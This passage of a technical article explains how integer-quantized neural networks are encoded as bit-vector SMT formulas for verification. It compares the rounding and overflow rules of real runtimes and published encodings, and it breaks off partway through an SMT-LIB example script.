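# Bit-vector and fixed-point SMT encodings of integer-quantized neural networks

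## Quantized networks, properties and SMT solvers

A quantized neural network is a neural network whose weights and neuron values are integers of a few bits, usually 4 to 8, where an ordinary network has 32-bit floating-point numbers. Phones and embedded devices run such networks because arithmetic on small integers is cheap. It is also inexact: every layer rounds and clamps its results, so the quantized network computes a slightly different function from the one that came out of training. A mathematical guarantee about the deployed network therefore has to concern the integers. One way to get such a guarantee is to translate the network, operation by operation, into a logical formula and give the formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of values for the variables makes a formula true. (SMT is short for satisfiability modulo theories.)

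### Neurons, layers and weights

A feed-forward network arranges its neurons in layers. The input layer holds the data, for instance one neuron for each pixel of a picture. One or more hidden layers follow, and the output layer holds the result. Every neuron after the input layer has a weight for each neuron of the layer before it, and one further constant, its bias. To find the neuron's value, the network multiplies each value of the previous layer by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum:

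x = ReLU(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

Training sets the weights and biases. Verification comes afterwards, when they are constants and only the inputs are unknown.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call these the active and inactive cases and attribute the difficulty of proving properties of a network to the choice between them. Once every neuron's case is known, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

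Quantized networks usually use ReLU-N, a variant of ReLU that clamps its input between 0 and a cap N. It equals ReLU(N − ReLU(N − x)), so a tool that accepts only plain ReLU can handle it in this form. In a classifier, each output neuron represents one class, and the network assigns the input to the class whose neuron has the largest value.

### Why devices run integer networks

*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys et al., 2017) introduced the integer scheme used in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones. The scheme suits devices such as phones, headsets and drones, which have little memory, must respond quickly, and sometimes have chips that support only integer arithmetic. Weights and neuron values are 8-bit integers. Each neuron sums the products of its weights and inputs in a 32-bit accumulator,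 then scales the sum and clamps it to the 8-bit range.

*Post-training quantization*, a page of Google's manual for LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), states that full integer quantization makes a model four times smaller and at least three times faster. The model shrinks by a factor of four because 8-bit values replace 32-bit ones. Some hardware, such as 8-bit microcontrollers and Google's Edge TPU accelerator, requires a network that uses only integers. Quantization can reduce accuracy, particularly in smaller networks, so Google recommends checking the accuracy of the quantized model before use. Such a check covers only a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification can give guarantees about inputs outside the sample.

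### Fixed-point numbers

The value of an m-bit word depends on whether it is read as unsigned or signed. In an unsigned word, the bits stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(m−1). Two's complement, the usual hardware format for signed integers, gives the top bit the value −2^(m−1) instead, so an 8-bit word covers −128 to 127 rather than 0 to 255. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010), the official definition of such words for SMT solvers, states the same rule as subtracting 2^m from the unsigned value when the top bit is 1.

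A fixed-point number is an integer n that represents n / 2^F, where F is the number of fractional bits. With 3 fractional bits in an 8-bit word, 3.25 is stored as 3.25 × 8 = 26, or 00011010 in binary. Placing the binary point before the last three bits gives 00011.010, which is 3.25. The number −3.25 is stored as −26, or 11100110, which is 230 when read as an unsigned integer. The same adder works for signed and unsigned integers. For example, 26 + 230 = 256, whose low eight bits are all zero, which matches 3.25 + (−3.25) = 0.

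This format runs from −16 to 15.875 in steps of 0.125. The number 3.3 falls between two steps and 20 is out of range, so a machine needs one rule for rounding and another for overflow. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a fixed-point arithmetic as the set of representable numbers together with a rounding mode and an overflow mode. Two chips with the same word length but different modes can therefore compute different functions from the same weights.

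The scheme of Jacob and colleagues is more general. A stored integer q represents the real number S(q − Z), where the scale S is any positive number and the zero-point Z is the integer that represents 0. Fixed-point numbers are the special case where S is 1/2^F and Z is 0. Much verification work uses this case because dividing by a power of two is just a bit shift.

### Properties and robustness

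A property of a network consists of an input condition φ and an output condition ψ, and it holds if every input that satisfies φ leads to an output that satisfies ψ. Katz and colleagues, for example, studied networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. In one of their properties, φ is that the other aircraft is sufficiently far away, and ψ is that the network outputs "clear of conflict".

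Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) argue in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that a verification problem must specify the network's arithmetic, which they call its interpretation, as well as its weights and the conditions to be checked. The same weights define different functions in real arithmetic, 32-bit floating point and 8-bit integer arithmetic, and a property that holds for one of these functions can fail for another.

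The standard property is robustness to small changes of the input. A classifier is robust at an input a, within a distance ε, if it assigns the same class to every input in which no coordinate differs from that of a by more than ε. An input within that distance that does change the class is an adversarial attack. In symbols, with z₁, …, zₘ for the output values and c for the class of a:

for every x, if |x − a|∞ ≤ ε, then zⱼ ≤ z_c for every class j

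The bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change in any one coordinate. The formula counts a tie between two outputs as robust, which matters somewhat when the outputs are small integers. Definitions of robustness also differ in what c is. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner use the class that the network assigns to a. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) use the correct label, so under their definition a network is never robust at an image it misclassifies.

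Testing cannot settle whether a network is robust, because even tiny changes to an input allow too many variants to check. Images in MNIST, a common benchmark of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey. If each pixel can change by at most one shade, it has up to three possible values, and the 784 pixels together allow about 10³⁷⁴ images around one original.

Properties can also relate two runs of one network or two different networks. Narodytska and colleagues define two networks as equivalent if they give equal outputs on all inputs, which is useful for checking whether compression has changed a network. Giacobbe and colleagues express fairness with two copies of one network. The inputs describe two students who differ only in gender, and the output condition bounds the difference between their predicted grades.

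### From validity to satisfiability

A formula is valid if it is true under every assignment of values to its variables, and satisfiable if it is true under at least one. A property is a claim of validity, since it speaks of every input. SMT solvers answer questions of satisfiability. The bridge is that a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, and the negation of "φ implies ψ" is "φ and not ψ". A verification query therefore has three parts, joined by "and":

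φ(x) and y = f(x) and not ψ(y)

The solver searches for an input x that meets the input condition and whose output y = f(x) violates the output condition. If it finds one, x is a counterexample, and running the network on x will confirm that the property fails. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the property is proved.

Suppose a single-neuron network computes y = ReLU(2x − 3) for an integer x from 0 to 3, and the claim is that y never exceeds 2. The query combines the conditions 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, y = ReLU(2x − 3) and y > 2. It is satisfiable, with x = 3 and y = 3, so the claim is false. For the weaker claim that y never exceeds 3, the third condition becomes y > 3. The four inputs give outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the query is unsatisfiable and the claim holds. For robustness, the third condition is a list of alternatives, because an attack succeeds if any other output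 exceeds z_c.

### SAT, SMT and QF_BV

The simplest problem of this kind is SAT, the satisfiability of propositional formulas, which connect true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". SAT solvers are highly developed, but propositional formulas have no numbers, so users must encode a sum bit by bit.

An SMT formula may contain symbols such as + and ≤, and a background theory fixes what they mean. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) lists real and integer arithmetic, arrays, floating-point numbers and bit-vectors among the usual theories. The standard gives solvers a common input language, and its accompanying library has more than 400,000 test problems.

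The choice of theory can change whether a formula is satisfiable. The formula "x + 1 ≤ x" is unsatisfiable over the real numbers, but x = 127 satisfies it over 8-bit two's complement words, because the addition wraps around to −128. A solver for real arithmetic will never report this case, although it can occur when a program runs on a chip.

A bit-vector is a fixed-width variable whose operations behave like those of machine integers. In the SMT-LIB standard, a logic is a background theory together with a restriction on the allowed formulas. The logic that matters most for quantized networks is QF_BV. SMT-LIB's *Logics* explains that BV stands for fixed-size bit-vectors and QF for "quantifier-free", meaning that "for all" and "there exists" do not occur inside the formula. Similarly, QF_LRA is the quantifier-free logic of linear real arithmetic. The lack of quantifiers is not a limitation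 here, because the negation has already turned "for every input" into a search for one input, which a solver can do without them.

The operations of QF_BV are close to a processor's instruction set. *QF_BV* (Ranise, Tinelli and Barrett, 2010) includes addition and multiplication modulo 2^m, shifts, comparisons for signed and unsigned words, and sign extension, which copies a signed number into a wider word without changing its value. An integer layer consists of these operations, so the formula can follow the hardware step by step. A QF_BV formula also has finitely many possible assignments, because its variables have finitely many bits in total. A solver can therefore always reach an answer in principle, though it may take impractically long.

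### Sound, complete and bit-precise

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always either proves the property or returns a true counterexample. Interval analysis, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron from the allowed inputs, is sound but incomplete. Its bounds contain every value that can occur, but usually also some that cannot, and when they are too wide to exclude a violation, the result is inconclusive. Attack searches that follow the network's gradient can find real violations but cannot prove that none exist. Giacobbe and colleagues also call such a search sound, but they mean that the attacks it finds are real.

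Soundness and completeness are relative to a model of the network. A real-valued verifier, which treats the network as a function on real numbers, can be sound and complete for that function and still give a wrong verdict on the integer version. We therefore call a method bit-precise if it models every rounding, clamp and overflow of a stated integer arithmetic exactly. Its proofs apply to the network running on a device only if the stated arithmetic matches the device's.

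### From real-valued tools to many-bit networks

Verifiers for real-valued networks came before those for quantized ones. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier dedicated tools handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their solver, Reluplex, added a rule for ReLU to a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and in 2017 it proved properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Later tools extended this approach, which depends on ReLU having just two straight pieces. Rounding breaks each piece into steps, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, which makes the linear methods extremely inefficient.

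Narodytska and colleagues gave the first exact treatment of a low-precision network. They encoded binarized networks, in which weights and neuron values are either −1 or 1, as propositional formulas for a SAT solver. For a network of five fully connected layers, they found an attack or proved that none existed on up to 95% of the images they considered. However, the encoding requires one-bit values, and Jacob and colleagues observe that networks often lose much of their accuracy when quantized to one bit.

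For networks quantized to more than one bit, the only method available for a time was gradient-based search, which can miss attacks. In 2020 Giacobbe and colleagues introduced the first complete method for these networks, which translates the whole network and its property into one QF_BV formula. They applied it to an MNIST classifier at precisions from 6 to 10 bits. Of the classifier's 890 neurons, 784 are input pixels, so the formula had to describe the computation of the other 106. In the same year other researchers proposed a separate SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic, and Henzinger and colleagues made the bit-vector formulas smaller and much faster to solve. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, November 2026) still described exact methods, whether based on SMT or integer programming, as computationally expensive and hard to scale.

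## Rounding, saturation and overflow in an integer layer

A bit-precise formula needs rules for every step between a layer's 8-bit inputs and its 8-bit outputs. These rules must specify the width of each intermediate result, where and in which direction the machine rounds, and how it handles numbers that do not fit. Jacob and colleagues set out such rules for phones, and Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* describes their current version. The main verification papers use simpler rules, which can reverse the verification result.

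### One neuron, step by step

*Quantize ONNX Models*, a manual page for Microsoft's inference software ONNX Runtime, also gives the value of a stored integer as S(q − Z). In LiteRT, inputs and neuron values lie between −128 and 127, and their zero-point can be any integer in that range. Weights lie between −127 and 127 and always have zero-point 0. Jacob and colleagues allowed a nonzero zero-point for weights, but Google dropped it because the runtime would have to multiply it by the sum of the inputs on every run. The weights of a convolution can have a separate scale for each output channel.

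Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and a ReLU follows it:

| Quantity | Scale | Zero-point | Real values | Stored integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.02 | −128 | 1.5 and 3 | −53 and 22 |
| Weights | 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 and −0.35 | 90 and −35 |
| Bias | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.4874 | 2,437 |
| Output | 0.045 | −128 | to be computed | to be computed |

On real numbers the result is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 3 + 0.4874 = 0.7874. The integer version subtracts the zero-point from each stored input, multiplies by the weights, and adds the products and the bias in a 32-bit accumulator:

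(−53 + 128) × 90 + (22 + 128) × (−35) + 2,437 = 3,937

One unit of the accumulator is worth 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so 3,937 represents 0.7874, and the neuron's arithmetic has introduced no error yet. The bias must use the same unit, so LiteRT sets the bias scale to the product of the input and weight scales. Jacob and colleagues give the bias 32 bits because each bias is added to many outputs of a layer, and a rounding error in it would shift all of them in the same direction.

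A real runtime rearranges the sum to avoid subtracting the zero-point from each input. It multiplies the stored inputs directly, which gives −53 × 90 − 22 × 35 = −5,540, and adds 128 × (90 − 35) = 7,040 to account for the zero-point. This correction depends only on constants, so software can add it to the bias in advance. A verification model that doesn't represent input zero-points can account for them by including the same correction in its bias.

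The accumulator rarely overflows. An input minus its zero-point is at most 255 in absolute value and a weight at most 127, so a product is at most 32,385. A signed 32-bit register can hold the sum of 66,311 such products, ignoring the bias.

Requantization then converts the accumulator from units of 0.0002 to units of 0.045 by multiplying it by M = 0.0002 / 0.045 = 1/225. To do this with integers, software factors M in advance into 2⁻⁷ × 128/225 and stores the second factor, about 0.5689, as the integer nearest to 128/225 × 2³¹, which is 1,221,679,586. The runtime multiplies the accumulator by this integer and shifts the product right by 31 + 7 = 38 places. Because the second factor always lies between 0.5 and 1, the stored integer has at least 30 bits of relative accuracy.

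In the example, 3,937 / 225 is about 17.498, which rounds to 17. The runtime adds the output's zero-point and obtains −111. This integer represents 17 × 0.045 = 0.765, so the neuron's output is off by about 0.022, half a step of the output scale.

Finally, the runtime saturates the result to the 8-bit range and applies the activation function as a further clamp. Here −128 represents zero, so saturation at −128 already implements ReLU. For ReLU6, the cap of 6 is 6 / 0.045 ≈ 133 steps above zero, so the clamp keeps the output between −128 and −128 + 133 = 5. Jacob and colleagues observe that trained networks tend to use the whole 8-bit range, in which case the activation clamp has no further effect.

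### Rounding modes

A right shift that drops the low bits of a two's complement number rounds down, towards minus infinity. Other rounding rules need extra arithmetic. The following table compares five common rules. The last three round to the nearest integer and differ only on ties, which are numbers exactly halfway between two integers.

| Exact value | Down | Towards zero | Nearest, ties up | Nearest, ties away from zero | Nearest, ties to even |
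|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| −1.5 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 1.75 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The rounding shift instruction of ARM processors breaks ties upward, so it rounds −12 / 2³ = −1.5 to −1. Jacob and colleagues report that, over many neurons, this produced an upward bias and a significant loss of accuracy. Their code therefore adds a correction that breaks ties away from zero and gives −2.

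Runtimes also differ in how many times they round. Older LiteRT code rounds once after multiplying by the stored factor and again after the shift. For the accumulator 3,937, the multiplication gives 2,239.72, which rounds to 2,240. The shift then divides by 2⁷, giving exactly 17.5, which rounds to 18. Newer code keeps the full 64-bit product and rounds once, which gives 17. In this neuron the two methods disagree on one positive accumulator value in every 225. In general, for a final shift of n places, they disagree on about one in 2ⁿ⁺¹.

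In *Issue Replicating TF-Lite Conv2D Quantized Inference Output*, a post on Google's developer forum, Jom Kuriakose describes trying to reproduce a quantized image classifier layer by layer. All types of layer matched except ordinary convolutions, where about 1% of the values in many layers were off by one. A reply traced the mismatch to single rounding in ordinary convolutions and double rounding in depthwise ones, which filter each channel separately.

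Double rounding can also make a deployed model's results differ from those seen in testing. Developers check a model in Python, where the optimized kernels (the routines that each compute one type of layer) round once, and then deploy it on a microcontroller whose reference kernels round twice. In *Standardize TFLM Reference Kernels to Single Rounding Requantization*, a proposal for Google's microcontroller software, veblush puts the rate of off-by-one results from double rounding at about 1.8% and proposes making single rounding the default everywhere.

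In a test of TensorFlow 2.21.0 reported in *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, one set of reference kernels rounded once for fully connected layers, ordinary convolutions and averages, but twice for additions, subtractions, multiplications and depthwise convolutions. Arm's *CMSIS NN Software Library*, a set of kernels for small Arm processors, follows the same quantization specification as Google's microcontroller software. However, it has a single compile-time switch between double and single rounding, which Arm warns may affect the output, and neither setting reproduces the mixture found in the test.

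PyTorch uses yet another rule. PyTorch's *Enable float only requantization. Part 1* describes converting the accumulator to a 32-bit floating-point number, multiplying by the scale, and rounding to the nearest integer with ties to even. This format has 24 significant bits, so the conversion itself can round accumulators above about 16.8 million. A bit-precise formula for this kernel has to model floating-point operations even though the network's weights and neuron values are integers.

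### Saturation and wrap-around

Suppose a neuron's requantized result, including the zero-point, is 300. Saturation to the signed 8-bit range replaces it with 127. Wrap-around keeps the low eight bits, which gives 300 − 256 = 44. With saturation, a larger sum never leads to a smaller output, whereas with wrap-around, one extra unit in the sum can turn the largest output into the smallest. LiteRT saturates its outputs, so an encoding that wraps them would describe a different network.

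Overflow can also happen inside the sum. ONNX Runtime's developers document a case on x86-64 processors with the AVX2 and AVX512 extensions, when neuron values are unsigned bytes and weights are signed bytes. The software uses a fast instruction, VPMADDUBSW, that adds two products in a signed 16-bit register and saturates at 32,767. Two products of 255 × 127 should add up to 64,770, so the instruction loses almost half of the total. The developers say this is generally not a big issue for the final result, but they recommend changing the format or using a smaller range of weights if a model's accuracy drops. ARM processors and newer x86-64 processors with the VNNI extension do not have the problem, so the same model file can give different results on two computers.

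Jacob and colleagues avoid this kind of overflow by excluding the weight −128. The product of a signed input and a weight then has a magnitude of at most 128 × 127 = 16,256, so the sum of two products fits in 16 bits.

The overflow rule also determines whether a verifier may reorder a sum. In signed 8-bit arithmetic with wrap-around, the first addition in 100 + 100 − 100 gives −56, and the subtraction then gives 100. With saturation, the first addition gives 127 and the final result is 27, but doing the subtraction first gives a final result of 100. Reordering is safe with wrap-around, or when the register is wide enough for every partial sum, but not in general with saturation.

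### The arithmetic in verification papers

Giacobbe and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues define a layer by equations and translate these into bit-vector formulas. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, start from the network's C code and replace its arithmetic operators with functions on fixed-point numbers. The three models differ from LiteRT and from one another:

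| | LiteRT | Giacobbe and colleagues | Henzinger and colleagues | Sena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | Any positive number | One power of two | A power of two for each neuron | One power of two |
| Zero-points | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bias | Added before scaling | Added after the shift | Added before the shift | Added last, in the narrow format |
| Rounding | Once or twice per output | Once per neuron | Once per neuron | After every multiplication |
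| Direction | To nearest | Towards zero in the text, down in the formula | Down | Set by the C functions |
| Numbers out of range | Output saturates | Output clamps; sums are wide enough | Output clamps | Results wrap around |

The restriction to powers of two has the largest effect on ordinary LiteRT models. The neuron above divides its accumulator by 225. The nearest power of two is 256, and 3,937 / 256 is about 15.4, so a verifier that used 256 would analyse a neuron that outputs 15 steps instead of 17. The published encodings therefore suit networks whose scales are already powers of two. Modelling an arbitrary LiteRT network requires multiplying by the 32-bit factor and using a wider intermediate result, which makes the formula larger.

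Henzinger and colleagues say that they round to the nearest representable value, but their equation takes the floor, which rounds down. For an accumulator of 7 and a shift of 2, the exact quotient is 7 / 4 = 1.75, so the equation gives 1, while the nearest integer is 2. Their model can still round to nearest, with ties going up, if the user adds half the divisor to the bias. In this example, that gives (7 + 2) / 4 = 2.25, and the floor is 2.

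The model of Sena and colleagues rounds each product to the narrow format before adding it to the sum, so a neuron with many inputs rounds many times. For example, in a format with one fractional bit, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 rounds down to 0, so the sum of two such products is also 0. Adding the unrounded products gives 0.5, which the format can represent. With hundreds of inputs, such errors can add up to many steps of the output. The model is correct for C code that rounds this way, but not for LiteRT, which keeps all products at full precision until the sum is complete.

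Sena and colleagues also warn that the chosen format must cover the range of the data. They write ⟨k, l⟩ for a format with k bits for the sign and integer part and l fractional bits. For values between −15.5 and 15.5, they recommend ⟨5, 2⟩ over ⟨2, 2⟩, which has only four bits. In ⟨2, 2⟩, 15.5 scales to the integer 62, and wraparound keeps only the low four bits, 1110. These encode the integer −2, which represents −0.5. Saturation would give 1.75 instead.

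### Rounding towards zero and rounding down

Giacobbe and colleagues define a neuron's value by dividing the sum of products by 2^F, dropping the fractional part, adding the bias and clamping. They describe this as rounding towards zero, "in practice, applying an arithmetic shift to the right", and their formula contains the shift. The two operations agree on positive sums but not on negative ones. With a sum of −3, a shift of 1 and a bias of 2, they give:

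- rounding towards zero: −3 / 2 = −1.5 becomes −1, and −1 + 2 = 1
- arithmetic shift: −1.5 becomes −2, and −2 + 2 = 0

ReLU leaves both results unchanged, so the neuron is active under the first rule and inactive under the second. The solver works on the formula, so a proof applies to a device that shifts. On a device that rounds towards zero, a neuron's output can be one step higher than in the proof.

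The discrepancy reaches the output only under certain conditions. The sum must be negative and not a multiple of 2^F, and the bias must be large enough to lift the result above zero. Otherwise ReLU replaces both versions by 0. (Both can also exceed the cap of ReLU-N, though this is less likely after a negative sum.)

The problem disappears if the neuron adds its bias before the shift, as in the model of Henzinger and colleagues. The bias of 2 must then be in the accumulator's unit, so it enters as 2 × 2 = 4. The sum is −3 + 4 = 1, and 1 / 2 rounds to 0 under both rules. More generally, both rules round a negative total to a number that is at most 0, which the clamp turns into 0. Verifying such a layer therefore doesn't depend on which of the two rules the device follows.

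### A property that depends on the rounding of inputs

Sena and colleagues use a small network to show why quantization matters for verification:

f(x, y) = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y)

The output f must never fall below 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), real arithmetic gives 0.004 for the first neuron and 2.741 for the second, so f is 2.745 and the requirement holds. Sena and colleagues report that a format with 4 integer bits and 6 fractional bits gives an output of 2.6867, which violates the requirement.

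The calculation is easy to repeat with integers, because 6 fractional bits mean steps of 1/64. The inputs are 0.749 × 64 = 47.936 and 0.498 × 64 = 31.872. The weights are whole numbers and every intermediate result fits the format, so only the conversion of the inputs can cause an error:

| Conversion of the inputs | x | y | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
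| Truncation | 47 | 31 | 94 − 93 = 1 | 47 + 124 = 171 | 172 / 64 = 2.6875 | Violated |
| To nearest | 48 | 32 | 96 − 96 = 0 | 48 + 128 = 176 | 176 / 64 = 2.75 | Holds |

The printed value of 2.6867 is not a multiple of 1/64 and presumably should be 2.6875. The violation is genuine if the device truncates its inputs. If it rounds them to nearest, the quantized network satisfies the requirement by a wider margin than the real-valued one, so fewer bits alone do not explain the failure.

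The threshold also needs a rounding rule. In steps of 1/64, 2.7 is 172.8. Rounding it down to 172 would make the truncated output of 172 acceptable and hide the violation. Rounding it up to 173 preserves the requirement's meaning, since every output is a whole number of steps. Sena and colleagues caution that users must check the rounding of the constants in a property for this reason.

### Finding undocumented rules by testing

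Manufacturers do not always publish the details of their hardware's arithmetic. Nvidia's manual, for example, does not specify the order of additions or the rounding in tensor cores, the units in its graphics processors that multiply small matrices. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, used SMT solvers to work out the rules for three generations of these units. They wrote competing hypotheses as formulas, used the solver to find an input for which the hypotheses predict different outputs, and ran that input on the hardware. The result eliminated at least one hypothesis, and they repeated the procedure for the next question.

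This method corrected an earlier finding, based on hand-written tests, that tensor cores round sums towards zero. For 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰, standard rounding towards zero gives 2 − 2⁻²³, the largest 32-bit floating-point number that does not exceed the exact result. The two older generations, Volta and Turing, return 2. Before adding, they shift the smaller number to align it with the larger one and discard the bits that drop out, so here they subtract nothing. The two rules differ only when the numbers have opposite signs, so hand-written tests can easily miss the difference.

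Valpey and colleagues also determined how many extra bits the hardware keeps for carries when it adds five numbers at once. The solver cvc5 took 73 seconds to find an input that requires three extra bits, and the hardware computed the sum correctly. They then proved that a fourth extra bit would never change the result. For the nine-number sums of the newer Ampere generation, the same query timed out after six hours. They modeled the accumulator with bit-vector operations because the standard SMT theory of floating-point numbers supports only IEEE-compliant addition.

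The tensor-core model covers 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers. Integer layers have fewer unknowns because integer sums are exact in a wide enough register. *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter* applies the same idea to integer layers without a solver. For each type of layer, a script builds a tiny model with two 8-bit inputs, which allow only 65,536 combinations. The script searches these for a case where single and double rounding give different outputs, then runs the model on that case to see which output TensorFlow returns.

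Such tests can identify the right rule only if it is among the candidates. They can reject a rule, but they cannot prove that a chip follows the remaining one on every input. Documentation cannot prove this either. Google warns that hardware makers may deviate slightly from the LiteRT specification, making their results not bit-exact, and it supplies tests with a tolerance for each operation. A bit-precise proof therefore needs separate evidence that the device follows the stated arithmetic.

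## Writing a layer as a bit-vector formula

Once a user has chosen the rounding and overflow rules, each neuron becomes a few equations between bit-vectors. The encoding below comes from Giacobbe and colleagues. Henzinger and colleagues later used it as the baseline for their faster version.

### Three variables per neuron

For every neuron after the input layer, the formula has three variables: s for the sum of products, t for the shifted and biased value, and x for the clamped output. If the neuron's inputs are x₁ to xₖ, the equations are:

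s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

t = b + ashr(s, F)

x = ite(t < 0, 0, ite(t ≥ M, M, t))

The weights w and the bias b are constant integers with F fractional bits. ashr is the arithmetic right shift, and ite(c, p, q), short for "if-then-else", equals p if c is true and q otherwise. M is N × 2^F, the integer that represents the cap of ReLU-N. Multiplying two numbers with F fractional bits gives a number with 2F fractional bits, so the sum is shifted right by F places to give it F fractional bits, like the bias. The formula for the whole network joins the equations of all neurons with "and".

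SMT-LIB defines the arithmetic right shift according to the top bit. If the top bit is 0, the bits move right and zeros fill the gap. If it is 1, the operation inverts all bits, shifts them as above, and inverts them again. For example, shifting −3 (1101 in four bits) by one place inverts it to 0010, shifts that to 0001, and inverts again to get 1110, which is −2, or −1.5 rounded down.

The outer ite must test the sign if the comparison with M is unsigned. An unsigned comparison treats −1 as the largest number of its width, so without the sign test it would clamp −1 to M instead of 0. For the nonnegative numbers that remain after the sign test, signed and unsigned comparisons agree.

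Operations in QF_BV also require operands of equal width, and a product is no wider than its factors. The formula therefore has to widen each neuron value before multiplying it. Sign extension does this by copying the top bit, so 1101 becomes 11111101, which is still −3. Unsigned data such as pixels need zero extension, because sign extension would turn a pixel of 200 (11001000) into −56.

The equations determine s, t and x once the inputs are known, so only the inputs are free to vary. In the MNIST network of Giacobbe and colleagues, which has layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, the 106 neurons after the input layer need 318 variables. Their sums contain 52,544 products, minus those whose weight is zero. Naming each result keeps the formula short. Without names, the formula would repeat the definition of each neuron in the first hidden layer 320 times, because each one feeds 32 neurons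 and each of those feeds 10 outputs.

The equations clamp the output neurons too. If two outputs both reach the cap, they tie, and the tie satisfies the robustness condition even if the unclamped values differ.

### How wide the accumulator must be

Addition and multiplication in QF_BV wrap around, so s needs enough bits for the largest sum that can occur. A signed B-bit number has magnitude at most 2^(B−1), so a product of two such numbers has magnitude at most 2^(2B−2), and a sum of k products at most k × 2^(2B−2). A signed P-bit register holds positive numbers up to 2^(P−1) − 1.

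Giacobbe and colleagues use a width P of 2B + log₂ k bits, which must be rounded up to a whole number. They allow 2B bits for each product and log₂ k more for adding k of them. At this width, 2^(P−1) is at least twice the largest possible sum, so the sum always fits. Rounding up log₂ 5 also gives the three extra carry bits that Valpey and colleagues found for five-number sums in tensor cores, and rounding up log₂ 9 gives four for nine-number sums.

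For 784 inputs at 8 bits, log₂ 784 is about 9.6, so the rule gives 16 + 9.6 = 25.6, or 26 bits. The rule of Henzinger and colleagues has one further bit. Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig (2023), in *A2Q*, a method for training networks to run on narrow accumulators, derive a slightly tighter bound that distinguishes signed from unsigned inputs:

| Bound for 784 products of 8-bit numbers | Before rounding up | Width |
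|---|---|---|
| Colbert and colleagues, signed inputs | 24.6 | 25 bits |
| Colbert and colleagues, unsigned inputs | 25.6 | 26 bits |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 25.6 | 26 bits |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 26.6 | 27 bits |

Multiplication confirms the first two rows. With signed inputs, the largest sum is 784 × 128 × 128 = 12,845,056, which fits in a 25-bit signed integer (maximum 16,777,215). With unsigned inputs, it is 784 × 255 × 128 = 25,589,760, which fits in a 26-bit signed integer (maximum 33,554,431). All four widths are safe for signed inputs, but the wider ones give the solver more bits to handle.

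The weights are constants, so a tool can also use their actual values. Colbert and colleagues bound the sum by the largest input times the total magnitude of the neuron's weights. If 784 weights have an average magnitude of 10, the total is 7,840. With unsigned 8-bit inputs, the sum is at most 7,840 × 255 = 1,999,200, which fits in 22 bits. This bound also covers every partial sum, regardless of the order of addition. Interval analysis can reduce the width further by using a property's limits on the inputs.

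The accumulator in the formula does not have to be as wide as the device's, which is usually 32 bits. A sum of 784 products fits in 26 bits, so a 26-bit variable holds the same value as the 32-bit register.

A formula with too few bits is still well formed, so the solver will return an answer about a different network without warning. Since 2023, the bit-vector theory of Barrett and colleagues has included the predicates `bvsaddo` and `bvsmulo`, which are true when a signed addition or multiplication, respectively, overflows. A user can ask the solver for a permitted input that makes at least one of these predicates true. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the chosen width is safe for that property.

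### A complete example in SMT-LIB

Consider a neuron with 4-bit values and one fractional bit, so that the integer n represents n / 2 and the format runs from −4 to 3.5. On real numbers, the neuron computes:

y = ReLU-3(0.5 + 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂)

The stored weights are 3 and −1, the stored bias is 1, and the cap M is 6. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and are stored as the integers 0, 1 or 2. The accumulator sums two products of 4-bit numbers, so it needs 8 + log₂ 2 = 9 bits. The script below defines the neuron and makes two queries.

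```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x1 (_ BitVec 4))
(declare-const x2 (_ BitVec 4))
(declare-const s (_ BitVec 9))
(declare-const t (_ BitVec 9))
(declare-const y (_ BitVec 4))

; the neuron: sum, shift and bias, clamp
(assert (= s (bvadd
  (bvmul (_ bv3 9) ((_ sign_extend 5) x1))
  (bvmul (bvneg (_ bv1 9)) ((_ sign_extend 5) x2)))))
(assert (= t (bvadd (_ bv1 9) (bvashr s (_ bv1 9)))))
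(assert (= y ((_ extract 3 0)
  (ite (bvslt t (_ bv0 9)) (_ bv0 9)
  (ite (bvsge t (_ bv6 9)) (_ bv6 9) t)))))

; both inputs lie between 0 and 1
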